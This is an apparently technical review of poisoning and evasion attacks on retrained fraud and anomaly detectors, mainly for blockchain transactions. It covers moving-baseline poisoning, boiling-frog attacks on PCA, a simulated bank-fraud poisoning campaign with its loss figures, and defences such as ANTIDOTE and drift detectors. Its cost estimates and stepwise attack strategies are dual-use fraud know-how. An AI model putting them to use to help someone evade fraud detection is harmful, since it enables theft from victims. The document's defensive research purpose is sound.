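In the study, adding nine features that describe an address's position in the network raised an XGBoost detector's recall from 53.4% to 84.1% and its precision from 86.9% to 93.8%. A random forest's recall rose less, from 78.9% to 82.3%. A detector that relies heavily on such features might be easier to mislead with extra transactions, but the study did not test this.

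## What happens when a detector keeps retraining on live transactions?

Poisoning experiments usually train the detector once on a fixed dataset, but a deployed detector needs regular retraining because both fraud and ordinary activity change over time. Each round adds recent transactions to the training data, so an attacker gets repeated chances to poison it and can build on earlier poisoning.

### The retraining loop

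A typical loop has five steps:

1. The current detector scores each new transaction.
2. The operator acts on the suspicious ones, for example by pausing a contract, and lets the others through.
3. Labels arrive later from analysts, victims and websites that tag addresses.
4. The operator adds the new transactions and labels to the training set and trains a new version.
5. The new version replaces the old one.

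Most transactions never get a label. If the operator treats unlabeled transactions as legitimate, any fraud the detector misses in Step 1 becomes an example of normal activity in Step 4, and the next version is slightly more likely to miss similar fraud.

Late labels make this worse. Suppose an operator retrains every two weeks and gets victims' reports five weeks after a theft. If the detector misses a theft on day 1, the theft is labeled legitimate in the training data on days 14 and 28, and the label is correct only in the training on day 42. For the four weeks from day 14 to day 42, the operator is using a detector that learned from a false label. The operator could avoid this by waiting six weeks before training on any transaction, but the detector would then always be six weeks behind new kinds of fraud.

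The retraining schedule also limits how quickly an attacker can increase the amount stolen per transaction. If each new version allows a 50% increase, four rounds of retraining in eight weeks multiply the amount by about five, while eight rounds in the same period multiply it by about 26. But frequent retraining also puts corrected labels to use sooner.

An anomaly detector can retrain without waiting for labels. Its operator can exclude flagged transactions from the next training set, but all transactions that score just below the threshold still go in.

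### A moving baseline

A simple anomaly detector might store 1,000 past values with a mean of 0 and flag any new value more than 10 from the mean. To get a value of 15 accepted, an attacker has to raise the mean to 5.

The attacker first sends a value of 10, the highest that the detector accepts. This raises the mean by about 0.01, so the next value can be 10.01, and so on. No single value triggers an alert. How many the attacker needs depends on what the detector forgets:

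| What happens to old values | Needed to move the mean by 5 | Needed to move it by 20 |
|---|---|---|
| The detector keeps them all | about 650 | about 6,400 |
| Each new value replaces one at the current mean | 500 | 2,000 |
| Each new value replaces the oldest | about 410 | about 1,160 |

If the detector keeps every value, each new one affects the mean less than the one before. After i values, the mean has moved by at most 10 · ln(1 + i/1000), so the number of values the attacker needs grows exponentially with the distance the mean must move. If the detector keeps only 1,000 values, replacing one at the current mean moves the mean by 0.01, and the number needed grows only in proportion to the distance. Dropping the oldest value instead helps the attacker even more at first, because it removes the legitimate values that were limiting how far the mean moved.

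Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, proved the results for the first two rules in general form. Nelson and Joseph had analysed the growing memory in 2006 and found it hard to poison. But a detector that never discards old data adapts very slowly to changes in legitimate activity, and the purpose of retraining is to keep up with those changes.

### How honest traffic limits the attack

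The table assumes that only the attacker's values arrive. In practice, honest values keep pulling the mean back. Let the attacker supply a share ν of all new values, and let m be how far the mean has moved. With replacement at the current mean, an attacker's value pushes the mean forward by 10/1000, while an average honest value pulls it back by m/1000. The two effects balance when

10ν = (1 − ν)m, or m = 10ν/(1 − ν).

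The share of values an attacker supplies limits how far they can move the mean on average, however long they continue. The limit is about 0.5 for an attacker who supplies 5% of the values and about 1.1 for one who supplies 10%. Moving the mean by 5 would take a third of all traffic.

This limit holds only while the detector accepts every honest value. As the mean moves, the detector starts to reject honest values on the far side, so they no longer pull the mean back. Kloft and Laskov therefore have the operator restore a safe version of the detector and pause updates whenever the false-positive rate exceeds a threshold. In the example, with a threshold of 0.5%, an attacker who supplies 5% of the traffic can move the mean by at most about 0.6.

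They tested their theory on 2,950 normal requests to a web server and 20 types of attack on such servers. When the attacker controlled all incoming traffic, the attacks succeeded by overwriting between 0% and 35% of the detector's 250 stored requests. They calculated that, with honest traffic included, the attacker would need to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of all traffic, depending on the attack. To check this, they simulated one attack with a calculated minimum of 15.2%. It failed when the attacker supplied 14% of the traffic and succeeded at 16%.

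Kloft and Laskov expected that supplying 5.5% to 15.2% of the traffic on a busy website would be very expensive. It might be affordable on a public ledger. Ethereum handles roughly 1.6 million transactions a day, so an attacker would have to add about 90,000 to 280,000 a day to reach that share. If basic transfers were enough, this would cost less than $3,000 a day at the fees of 5 May 2026. Scammers' dust transfers already make up a similar share. A detector that models one contract with 100 calls a day would be easier still to poison, since the attacker would need only 6 to 18 extra calls a day. These figures assume that the attacker's goal lies no further outside the normal range than the web attacks did, which was at most 18% of the range's radius.

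The same kind of calculation is possible for other detectors. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, a Purdue University dissertation, estimates the minimum number of harmless-looking examples an attacker needs against three widely used methods and checks the estimates on standard test data.

### Boiling the frog

The best-known early experiments concern a detector for a large computer network that used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few combinations of measurements that vary the most. The detector treated variation along four of these combinations as normal and raised an alarm when the remaining traffic was too large.

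An attacker who plans to flood one route through a network can first send extra traffic along it in irregular amounts. At the next weekly retraining, a detector based on principal component analysis (PCA) learns to treat large variation on that route as normal, so it is less likely to flag the later flood. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues tested this in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), using data from Abilene, a US research network. The detector missed 4% of floods when trained on clean data, about 8% after a week in which the attacker added an average of 4% to the traffic on the affected links, and 24% after a week with 10% extra.

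That attacker knew only the current traffic at the point where it entered the network. In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) also tested an attacker who knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic. When this attacker added 10% extra traffic, the miss rate rose to 38%. They considered such knowledge unrealistic for a computer network. On a public ledger, an attacker can see all past transactions, though not future ones.

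The researchers also spread the poisoning over several weeks and called this a Boiling Frog attack, after the folk tale about a frog that doesn't notice the water slowly heating. Each week the attacker adds slightly more traffic. The operator removes whatever the detector flags and retrains it on the rest, so the detector learns to treat each increase as normal before the next one comes. The 2008 paper reports a 50% chance of evasion after three weeks of 5% weekly traffic growth.

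The 2009 study tested this slow attack on simulated traffic because the real traffic changed so much that the PCA detector did not work consistently from one week to the next, even without an attacker. Blockchain activity also changes quickly. For example, dust jumped after the Fusaka upgrade. Such changes could hide slow poisoning or undo it before the attacker benefits.

PCA measures variation with the standard deviation, which a few extreme values can inflate. ANTIDOTE, the defence that gives the 2009 paper its name, instead uses the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the values from their own median. For the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, the median absolute deviation is 1. If the last value becomes 1,000, it stays at 1, while the standard deviation grows about tenfold. ANTIDOTE also uses medians to set its alarm threshold.

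Rubinstein and colleagues found that poisoning had little effect on ANTIDOTE, and that ANTIDOTE performed about as well as PCA on clean data. ANTIDOTE works as long as the poisoned values are a minority. But it reduces the influence of every unusual value, so a fraud detector built this way might learn little from rare but legitimate activity.

Some retrained detectors may be inherently harder to poison. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, studied autoencoders, neural networks that learn to reproduce normal data and flag whatever they reproduce badly. Their results suggest that autoencoders monitoring industrial control systems resist poisoning better than detectors in other fields. This may not hold for payments, which don't follow the fairly strict rules that physical processes do.

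### The loop at a bank

In *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023) at the Politecnico di Milano simulated this retraining loop for a bank. They used two sets of real transfers from an Italian bank, with mostly artificial frauds added. They trained the bank's detectors on the newer set, which had about 476,000 transfers, 1% of them fraudulent.

The attacker controls the accounts of 30 customers, for instance through malware, and can see their past payments. The attacker chooses times and amounts for fraudulent transfers that imitate each customer's payments, then tests them on a substitute detector trained on the bank's older data. If the substitute flags a transfer, the attacker lowers the amount and tries again. Once a transfer passes, the attacker submits it to the bank. If the real detector flags it, the bank blocks that customer's account. Otherwise, the theft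 succeeds and the transfer enters the training set as legitimate. After the next retraining, the attacker tries larger amounts.

The simulated attacks lasted up to eight weeks. The team compared attackers with three levels of knowledge about the detector. An attacker with no knowledge had only the victims' payments and the older data. One with partial knowledge also knew the features and the retraining schedule, and one with full knowledge knew everything about the detector. The table shows averages over three runs for the greediest strategy, with retraining every two weeks. "Active learning" refers to a random forest combined with an autoencoder.

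| Detector | Stolen, no knowledge | Victims protected, no knowledge | Stolen, partial knowledge | Stolen, full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | €65,107 | 91% | €105,473 | €347,093 |
| Active learning | €62,549 | 84% | €60,338 | €279,612 |
| XGBoost | €264,530 | 71% | €190,480 | €468,046 |
| Logistic regression | €238,913 | 70% | €371,697 | €871,092 |
| Neural network | €273,443 | 60% | €310,000 | €488,120 |
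| Support vector machine | €349,876 | 57% | €304,903 | €1,029,231 |

A detector that eventually protected most victims could still allow large losses first. XGBoost typically took about ten days to catch a fraud. An attacker with full knowledge could test every transfer on an exact copy of the detector, so the bank never caught one. Attackers with partial knowledge did not consistently do better than those with none.

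The detectors also wrongly flagged between 4% and 9% of legitimate transfers, and at most 21% of their alerts were correct. On a ledger with a million legitimate transfers a day, that would mean at least 40,000 false alarms daily. A blockchain operator would have to set a more lenient threshold, which would make the attacker's first step easier.

### How much of the loss came from retraining?

The study does not separate the effects of poisoning from those of evasion. Every theft first had to evade the detector, and the experiments did not include a detector that never retrained, so it is unclear how much the attacker would have stolen without retraining. The attacker also planned to raise the amounts each round regardless, so growing losses do not prove that the training data had weakened the detector.

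The results suggest that retraining often mattered less than one might expect. Successful frauds made up only 0.01% to 0.04% of all transfers, or roughly 50 to 200. In most cases, retraining every week instead of every two weeks made no substantial difference, even though more rounds might have led to larger thefts. The exception was the neural network when the attacker had full knowledge. Its losses were €728,843 to €913,697 with weekly retraining, depending on the attacker's strategy, compared with €461,355 to €555,422 with retraining every two weeks.

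An accepted fraud can also help the attacker before any retraining. The detectors used features computed from each customer's history, such as the number of payments to the same account in the past 30 days. After one theft gets through, the thief's account is no longer new to that customer, so the next payment to it may look more normal. Blockchain detectors that rely on account histories have the same weakness.

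A better attack can steal considerably more through domestic transfers. *Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, Ventura's 2021–22 Politecnico thesis, combined several models into a more reliable substitute detector and let the attacker adjust more features. Each attack targeted 15 victims. With full knowledge and a cautious strategy, the attacker stole between about €975,000 and more than €2.5 million through transfers within Italy. An earlier thesis by Monti had reached at most €750,000 with 30 victims. For transfers abroad, which look more suspicious, the new attack took up to about €175,000, less than Monti's maximum of €220,000.

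When attackers had partial knowledge, the banks' detectors caught between 0% and 50% of Ventura's attacks, compared with more than 58% of Monti's. Raising only the payment amounts generally worked better than raising both the amounts and the number of payments, especially against detectors that retrained every two weeks.

### Training on imitation frauds

Paladini and colleagues also tested a defence that adds imitation frauds to the training data. Before each retraining, the bank takes random legitimate transfers and changes the details a thief could not copy, such as the recipient's account and the internet connection. It keeps the amount and time, since a careful thief would choose plausible ones. It then runs the altered transfers through its detector, labels those that pass as fraud, and adds them to the training set.

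Losses to the greedy attacker with no knowledge fell from €264,530 to zero for XGBoost and from €349,876 to €30,637 for the support vector machine. For active learning, they fell only from €62,549 to €54,517, and they rose by 32% when the attacker was more cautious. An attacker with full knowledge still escaped detection almost every time but stole 18% to 84% less, because fewer profitable transfers could get through.

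The defence mainly stopped the first theft from each victim. It was less effective once a fraud had got through, and in some cases the weekly thefts then grew faster than before. It also raised false alarms by 13% to 83%, depending on the detector. If the same happened to a blockchain detector with 4,995 false alarms a day, the daily total would rise to between about 5,700 and 9,100.

Two filters that removed unusual examples before training brought no consistent benefit, because the attacker had designed the frauds to look like ordinary payments.

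The test may have overstated how well the defence works, because the bank knew roughly how the attacker would operate. An attacker who copied the recipient details of earlier payments, or used accounts that victims already paid, might not resemble the imitations. On a blockchain, the operator would have to work out which features a thief can't fake, and an attacker can easily influence many features.

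### What would change on a public ledger?

The bank simulation comes closest to fully testing the retraining loop, but it would not carry over directly to a blockchain. Some differences help the attacker. Paladini and colleagues note that their attacker needs a set of real bank transfers, which banks do not publish. Blockchain transactions are public, so an attacker can train a substitute detector on much the same data as the operator uses.

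The bank attacker also had to steal successfully to poison the data. On a blockchain, an attacker can send money between their own accounts thousands of times and lose only the fees. These transfers have no victim to report them, so a false "legitimate" label may never be corrected. Accepted frauds in the bank simulation also kept their false label for the whole attack, but this is less plausible at a real bank, where customers would probably notice large sums missing within eight weeks.

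Blocking an attack is also harder on a blockchain. The bank could stop the attack on a customer after one correct alert. A blockchain operator may pause its own contract or freeze deposits at an exchange, but often can't stop an address from sending money elsewhere. An attacker whose address is flagged can continue from a new one.

The operator of a blockchain detector has an advantage because the attacker gets less feedback. The bank's attacker learned at once whether a transfer had passed, but a transaction on a ledger can go through whether or not an outside detector flags it. The attacker may therefore not know which transactions will enter the next training set as legitimate. Public tags and frozen accounts reveal some of this, usually after a delay.

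### Missed fraud, alert floods and recovery

A seemingly small shift can have a large effect on a live service. The invented chain described earlier handles a million transactions a day, 1,000 of them illicit. If poisoning raised the detector's miss rate from 4% to 24%, as it did in the 2008 network study, the detector would miss 240 illicit transactions a day instead of 40. If the operator took three weeks to notice and repair the damage, about 4,200 more would get through.

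Poisoning can also make a detector raise many false alarms. In the moving-baseline example, if honest values were spread evenly between −10 and 10, moving the mean to 5 would make the detector flag everything below −5, which is a quarter of honest activity. On the invented chain, this would be almost 250,000 false alarms a day. These alarms would help an attacker who wants the operator to switch the detector off, but one who wants to stay hidden has to avoid them, perhaps by shifting the baseline less or by moving it away from the side with few honest values.

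Recovery can take longer than the attack. Suppose the attacker stops after moving the mean by 5, and the honest values that follow are all at the original mean. A detector that replaces its oldest values needs about 970 honest ones to bring the mean back within 0.5 of its original value. One that replaces a value at the current mean needs about 2,300, and one that keeps everything, which is the hardest to poison, needs about 14,800.

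It can take even longer if the detector rejects some of the honest values. With values spread evenly between −10 and 10, it would reject the ones furthest from the poisoned mean, which would have helped the most. For the detector that replaces values at the current mean, this doubles the number of honest values that must arrive and pass the threshold, to about 4,600.

A supervised detector recovers when the operator corrects or removes the false labels, or when those labels become too old to matter. The Milan detectors reduced a transaction's weight slowly as it aged, to half after about four months and 37% after six. Such a detector gives the attacker's most recent frauds nearly full weight and would keep learning from undiscovered ones long after the attack stopped.

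## How can an operator tell poisoning from ordinary change?

A detector may miss more fraud than expected because someone poisoned its training data, because fraud has changed, or because the detector was never as good as its test scores suggested. An operator who confuses these causes may throw away good training data, or respond to an attack by retraining on more poisoned data.

### A collapse without an attacker

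A well-known example in the Elliptic dataset is the closure of a dark market (an online marketplace for illegal goods) at time step 43, around July 2017. According to *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability*, the illicit share of labelled transactions fell from 11.1% in step 42 to 1.8% in step 43 and 0.3% in step 46. It was back at 11.8% by step 49.

Every detector in that paper collapsed after step 42, including the random forest. For one version of GraphSAGE, a GNN, the paper reports an average F1 of 0.38 over steps 35 to 42 and 0.03 over steps 43 to 49.

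The paper attributes the collapse to the falling share of fraud, but that can only be part of the explanation. Rarer fraud lowers precision but shouldn't affect recall, which fell from 54% to 9%. In step 49, when the share of fraud was back at its training level, recall was 4% and precision was 2%. Picking transactions at random would have given a precision of about 12%. The later fraud probably looked different from the fraud in the training data.

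### GNNs under a stricter test

The same paper, from April 2026, re-examined the common belief that GNNs do better on Elliptic than models without a graph. Earlier studies had usually let the GNN see the whole graph during training, including unlabelled transactions from the test period. The new tests trained each model only on the first 34 steps. The main results are averages over ten runs with different random starting points:

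| Model | Uses links? | F1 on steps 35–49 |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | No | 0.821 |
| XGBoost | No | 0.775 |
| GraphSAGE | Yes | 0.689 |
| Graph attention network | Yes | 0.610 |
| Plain neural network | No | 0.549 |
| Logistic regression | No | 0.53 |
| Graph convolutional network | Yes | 0.503 |

The neural networks had a small unfair advantage, because the test-period F1 decided when their training stopped. The random forest still beat them all.

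GraphSAGE performed much worse when it had access to the test period during training, with an F1 of 0.294 instead of 0.689. The paper's explanation is that links carried features from test transactions into training ones, but Elliptic has no links between time steps. A more likely route is batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values using averages over all the transactions being processed.

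The paper also reports that GraphSAGE did worse with the real links. Replacing them with random ones raised its F1 from 0.290 to 0.380, and removing them raised it to 0.316. However, the starting score of 0.290 matches the run that used data from the test period, so this experiment probably had the same fault. In a cleaner comparison, a random forest received the original features plus the output of a neural network. Its F1 was 0.699 when that network used the links and 0.680 when it didn't. The links therefore helped slightly, but the forest did best on the original features alone, at 0.823.

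An operator worried about poisoning has reason to try a detector without a graph first, because it gives an attacker fewer ways to exploit links between transactions. But Elliptic's own features still include summaries of each transaction's neighbours.

### Test scores that were too good

Leakage happens when a test lets a detector use information it would not have in practice, which makes the detector look more reliable than it is. In an earlier draft of the April 2026 paper, GraphSAGE combined with a random forest had an F1 of 0.807. That score fell to 0.699 once training excluded the test period.

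Liang and colleagues found a much larger effect in Elliptic++, where the task is to classify addresses. They identified two sources of leakage. First, the original study split the addresses by their position in the file, so training and test addresses came from the same weeks, and a detector could score well by recognising patterns specific to those weeks. Second, the features summarise everything an address did in the dataset, including activity after the training period ended.

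The team first replaced the split with one based on time, training on addresses that first appeared in steps 1 to 34 and testing on those that first appeared later. They then recomputed the training addresses' features using only data up to the end of step 34.

| Test | Random forest precision | Random forest recall | Random forest F1 | Logistic regression F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.6% | 78.7% | 0.846 | 0.110 |
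| Split by time | 38.1% | 19.6% | 0.257 | 0.288 |
| Split by time, recomputed features | 40.7% | 22.8% | 0.291 | 0.285 |

Most of the apparent skill came from how the data was split into training and test sets. Recomputing the features changed only 1.45% of training addresses. A change in the share of fraud can't explain the drop either, since 5.4% of training addresses and 5.3% of test addresses were illicit. Both models used default settings, so a tuned detector might do better, but the gap is too large for tuning alone to explain.

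Liang and colleagues also point out that the April 2026 tests used Elliptic's original transaction features, which contain information from after the test period, so the random forest's 0.821 is probably too high as well.

A leaky test gives the operator a baseline that is too high. An operator who expects to catch 79% of illicit addresses but catches only 23% might spend weeks looking for a poisoning attack that never happened.

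### Separating a changed world from a changed model

On a live service, the transactions change all the time and the model changes at each retraining. An operator can separate the two by holding one fixed. Suppose an operator keeps January's detector and a set of confirmed fraud cases from January, then does the same in March. These invented figures show the recall of each detector on each set:

| | January's fraud | March's fraud |
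|---|---|---|
| January's detector | 90% | 55% |
| March's detector | 60% | 85% |

January's detector has not changed, so its drop to 55% means that fraud has changed, perhaps because thieves have learned to evade it. Poisoned training data added after January could not have caused that drop. The retrained detector's 60% on the January cases is more suspicious, because the cases are the same and retraining must have made the detector worse at recognising them. This could be poisoning, or new training data may have replaced the examples of an older type of fraud. The operator would next look at the missed January cases and at the recent training examples that most resemble them.

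This comparison needs confirmed labels, which may take weeks to arrive. Operators can watch other signals in the meantime, but each one misses some kinds of poisoning.

**Input distribution.** The operator compares the features of recent transactions with those of older ones. This would reveal a flood of planted transfers, but a fee cut could also shift the features. It would miss label flipping, which leaves the features unchanged. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) distinguishes data drift, a change in the inputs P(X), from concept drift, a change in the labels that go with given inputs, P(y|X). Many methods described as concept drift detectors work only if the inputs change too. On Elliptic, a standard measure of the distance between test and training features stayed between 0.20 and 0.31 throughout the test period and did not jump when the detectors collapsed. Fraud made up at most 15% of labelled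 transactions in each test step, so even a complete change in its features would have shifted the overall distribution only slightly.

The operator can track how many transactions score above the alert threshold. This needs no labels and would quickly reveal poisoning that causes a flood of false alarms or clears a whole class of accounts. But alerts also fall when a dark market closes. To rule out changes in the transactions themselves, the operator can rescore a stored batch of old transactions with each new version of the model, since only a change in the model can change those scores. Poisoning that protects only a few accounts would hardly change the overall distribution of scores.

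An operator can measure each new version's error on a trusted set of cases that it never trains on. Analysts check the labels in this set by hand. Bulk label flipping should raise the next version's error on the set. But the set has to contain cases like those the attacker is targeting, and it goes out of date. The test would also miss most backdoors, which leave accuracy almost unchanged on cases without the trigger.

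The operator can run the previous version of the detector alongside the new one and list the transactions they classify differently. If the new version clears 40 accounts that the old one flagged, an analyst can check those 40. This would also reveal a backdoor, but only when a thief used the trigger, and only if the old version had no backdoor and would have flagged the transaction. Slow poisoning is harder to see because each version differs little from the last. Comparing the new version with an even older one would reveal more of it, but also more differences caused by ordinary change.

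Some evidence supports this last signal. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) tracked the disagreement between a model that made predictions and a separate one kept for detecting attacks. The disagreement jumped when the attack began and was fairly stable before and after. The attack seems to have been evasion, so the result may not carry over to poisoning, which could corrupt both models.

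A second model that works differently from the first can also catch some backdoors. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) tests a malware classifier paired with a tool that sends the 500 most unusual files to an analyst. To succeed, an attacker's file had to pass as harmless and stay out of those 500. A clean-label backdoor, planted by adding a trigger to harmless files, worked 87% to 100% of the time against the classifier alone, even with only 100 poisoned files in one dataset.

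Adding more poisoned files sometimes made the attack on the pair of tools less successful. One of the tools, an autoencoder, had to keep many similar poisoned files apart in its compressed representation to reconstruct them accurately, and this moved files with the trigger away from the centre of the harmless group. In one set of tests, their average distance from that centre grew from 1.15 to 2.33 as the number of poisoned files rose from 100 to 1,000. A larger autoencoder had more capacity, and the distance hardly changed.

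### When the attacker fakes a change

Some operators automate all this with a drift detector, a program that monitors a data stream and signals when the model needs replacing. Many drift detectors track the model's errors. When errors reach a first threshold, the detector starts saving recent examples, and when they reach a second, it replaces the model with one trained on those examples. An attacker can trigger this process with a burst of false data, causing the operator to replace a good model with one trained partly on that data.

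*Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) showed that data can also change in ways that common drift detectors fail to detect.

Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, built a drift detector meant to ignore false changes and still notice real ones. It uses a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that compresses each example and then reconstructs its features and label. For an example with features xᵢ and label entries yₖ, the reconstruction error is

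R = √( Σᵢ(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)² + Σₖ(yₖ − ỹₖ)² ),

where x̃ᵢ and ỹₖ are the reconstructed values. The second sum lets the method notice labels that no longer fit the features, which a monitor of inputs alone cannot do. The program averages R over batches of 25 to 100 examples, fits a trend to the averages, and signals drift when the earlier trend no longer helps to predict the next one.

Two additions make the detector harder to poison. One reduces the influence of extreme examples on weight updates. The other models noise in the inputs and switches off any input that seems corrupted.

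The tests used 12 data streams with one to ten million examples each. Six were artificial, and the rest included network attacks and physics data but no blockchain transactions. One attack flipped 5% to 25% of labels at random. The other inserted 10 to 100 false "concepts", each a group of 250 artificial examples that followed a consistent pattern.

They measured how well a classifier performed when it relied on each drift detector. Their formula defines the measure as the share of performance lost, but they treat higher values as better, so the figures probably show the share kept. The table gives averages over the 12 streams for the new method, the best of five older ones, and the Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM), which tracks the distance between consecutive errors.

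| Attack | Examples with labels | New method | Best older method | EDDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | All | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Flipped labels | 5–30% | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| False concepts | All | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| False concepts | 5–30% | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.26 |

False concepts did more damage than flipped labels with far less poison, since even 100 false concepts contain only 25,000 examples, at most 2.5% of a stream. Consistent false data can look like a real change, while random flips look like noise. Both additions were necessary, as reducing the influence of extreme examples helped more against flipped labels and the noise model helped more against false concepts.

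The attacks in these tests did not adapt to the new method. The method also relies on Korycki and Krawczyk's assumption that poison will be a small part of the stream, while a real change becomes more and more common. This may fail for fraud, because a new type of fraud is also a small, consistent group of unusual transactions, and a drift detector that resists false concepts might ignore it.

More recent tests show that the number of alarms from an ordinary drift detector is, by itself, a poor guide to whether an attack is under way. In *Online AutoML*, Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026) flipped labels in a stream of traffic from internet-connected devices. With one type of decision tree, the drift detector EDDM raised 13 alarms on clean labels, 13 with 40% of labels flipped, and 10 with all of them flipped, even though flipping them all cut the tree's accuracy from 94% to 6%. This is a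 weak test, because the tree's scores suggest that it gave every connection the same label. With another model, the number of alarms rose from none to 15 at 40%, but with a third it fell from 13 to 3.

### Recovering a poisoned detector

*Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (2024) points out that poison has often already affected the model by the time an operator is confident of an attack. The operator can't remove the poisoned transactions from the ledger, and leaving them out of the training set may not be enough. If some of them are payments to strangers, the operator also has to recompute the strangers' features without those payments.

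The quickest response is to go back to a saved model. This works only if the model was saved before the poisoning began, which is hard to know when an attacker has worked slowly. The old model also lacks everything the detector has learned since. On Elliptic, a model saved before step 43 would have been of little use afterwards.

Retraining without the suspect data keeps what the model learned from the rest of the newer data, and it can be quick. In the April 2026 tests, the random forest trained on Elliptic in under a minute and GraphSAGE in six to ten minutes, both on an ordinary Apple processor. A model like BlockGPT would need far more computing power.

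Finding the poison is the hard part, and how much of it the operator has to find depends on the attack. In the earlier example, an attacker added 60 accounts with false licit labels to a decision-tree leaf with 40 illicit and 10 licit accounts. The operator can miss 29 of the 60 and still repair this leaf, because removing the other 31 leaves 40 illicit and 39 licit accounts, which brings the score back above 0.5.

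Missing some of the poison is a bigger problem when the attack is a backdoor. *Potion* (2024), a study of image classifiers with 0.2% to 2% of their training data poisoned, explains that retraining can fail if the operator has found only some of the poison, because the new model learns the same trigger from the rest.

An operator can also remove one group of training examples at a time and see how the predictions change, an approach that *Markov Chain Monte Carlo-Based Machine Unlearning* (2022) considers. The operator could group labels by the person who supplied them. If leaving out one contributor's labels makes the detector flag dozens of accounts that it had cleared, those labels need checking.

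Doing this for many groups means training many models. Machine unlearning tries to avoid this by adjusting a trained model so that it behaves roughly as if it had never seen certain examples. Some methods keep an estimate of the resulting error and retrain from scratch when it passes a limit. *Hard to Forget* (2021) showed that an attacker can exploit this by submitting chosen data and then asking for its removal. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) explains that the chosen data increase the error, so the operator must retrain more often and loses the time unlearning was supposed to save. The attack would hardly matter for a random forest that trains in a minute.

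*Survey of Security and Data Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (2024) discusses poisoning and unlearning in finance, including fraud detection. There appears to be no published test of unlearning on blockchain transactions. Retraining is simpler than unlearning for detectors as small as those trained on Elliptic.

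## Which data checks and training methods have been tested?

Repairing a poisoned detector is slow, so operators would rather keep poison from affecting it. They can use data sanitisation, which removes or down-weights suspect examples before training, or a training method that limits how much any one example can change the detector. No one has tested either approach against poisoning in the two blockchain detectors presented as resistant to attackers.

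### AHEAD and ARCADE

*AHEAD* (Kamran, Rehan and colleagues, 2024) combines 15 models into one Ethereum detector. It divides the models into five groups of three and trains each group on its own random sample with the same mix of classes. It averages the models' probabilities within each group, then averages the five group results. Kamran and colleagues write that giving each group separate data "minimizes the impact of data poisoning attacks".

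AHEAD was tested against evasion, not poisoning. It was trained on clean data, and the features of the test transactions were then altered. Its accuracy fell from 98.85% to 95.97%, while the best single model scored 90.52% on the altered data. Training each model on a separate random sample may not help much against poisoning, because if an attacker controls 5% of the training set, about 5% of each sample will be poisoned too.

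Even the score on clean data may be too high. Only 14,250 of the dataset's 71,250 transactions were anomalous, so the team balanced it with ADASYN, which creates artificial examples of rare classes from real ones. Afterwards, about seven in eight anomalous examples were artificial. The team appears to have done this before splitting the data into training and test sets, so some test examples may closely resemble training ones. ADASYN also creates more examples where a class is harder to learn. A legitimate transaction falsely labeled "anomalous" would probably count as hard, so ADASYN could multiply an attacker's false labels.

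The same team's next detector, *ARCADE* (Kamran, Rehan and colleagues, 2025), uses the same dataset. Three tree-based models each make a prediction, and a fourth learns to combine their predictions. The team also added features, such as the time since the sender's and receiver's last transactions and the number of different addresses each had dealt with. ARCADE's accuracy on clean data was 99.65%.

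The team simulated attacks by multiplying one to seven features of the test transactions by random factors. The table shows accuracy for three sizes of change.

| Largest change | One feature altered | Four altered | Seven altered | Seven altered, without the added features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.4% | 98.0% | 96.8% | 94.6% |
| 25% | 97.9% | 92.6% | 86.9% | 74.0% |
| 75% | 96.7% | 87.5% | 79.0% | 62.5% |

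The paper's text gives 78.02% instead of 79.00% for the most extreme case. Both figures are below the 80% that a detector would score if it never raised an alert, because 57,000 of the 71,250 transactions are normal. The added features clearly helped, but accuracy alone does not show how many anomalous transactions ARCADE still caught.

Random changes also imitate an attacker poorly, because an attacker would look for the most harmful change. ARCADE's inputs include a code number for the receiver's address, and multiplying that number by 1.5 gives the code for an unrelated address or for none.

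These results don't directly measure resistance to poisoning, because the training data stayed clean throughout. A poisoning test would alter the training data, retrain the detector and then score unaltered transactions. A detector that handles noisy inputs well can still learn from false labels. Some of ARCADE's added features might even help a poisoner, because a tiny payment to a stranger resets the time since the stranger's last incoming transaction and can add one to the number of addresses that have paid them.

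### Changing one feature at a time

Ahod Alghuried and David Mohaisen of the University of Central Florida tested how easily small changes fool Ethereum phishing detectors in *Simple Perturbations Subvert Ethereum Phishing Transactions Detection* (2024). Alghuried, Alkinoon and colleagues added results for a defence in an expanded version, *Evaluating the Vulnerability of ML-Based Ethereum Phishing Detectors to Single-Feature Adversarial Perturbations* (2025). Both papers study evasion attacks rather than poisoning.

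The main tests used 23,472 transactions, of which 7,483 were phishing. The team compared a random forest, a single decision tree and a nearest-neighbour model, which gives each transaction the most common label among the most similar training transactions. The table shows recall for phishing after the team changed one feature of every transaction.

| Change | Random forest | Decision tree | Nearest neighbours |
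|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 98–100% |
| Time moved one day later | 86% | 88% | 62% |
| Sender replaced | 60% | 79% | 67% |
| Receiver replaced | 51% | 83% | 93% |
| Value raised uniformly | 2% | 2% | 98% |

No model was the most robust against every change. The paper describes the uniform rise as a fixed 1%, but random percentage changes had almost no effect, so the team probably added the same amount to every transaction. After the uniform rise, the random forest flagged only 119 transactions in the whole dataset. The paper's table seems to swap the phishing and legitimate columns for this test, and the figures above correct for that.

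The perfect scores in the first row are suspicious. The paper reports testing on a held-out 20% of the data, but the totals in its tables match the full dataset, so the models were probably tested partly on transactions they had been trained on.

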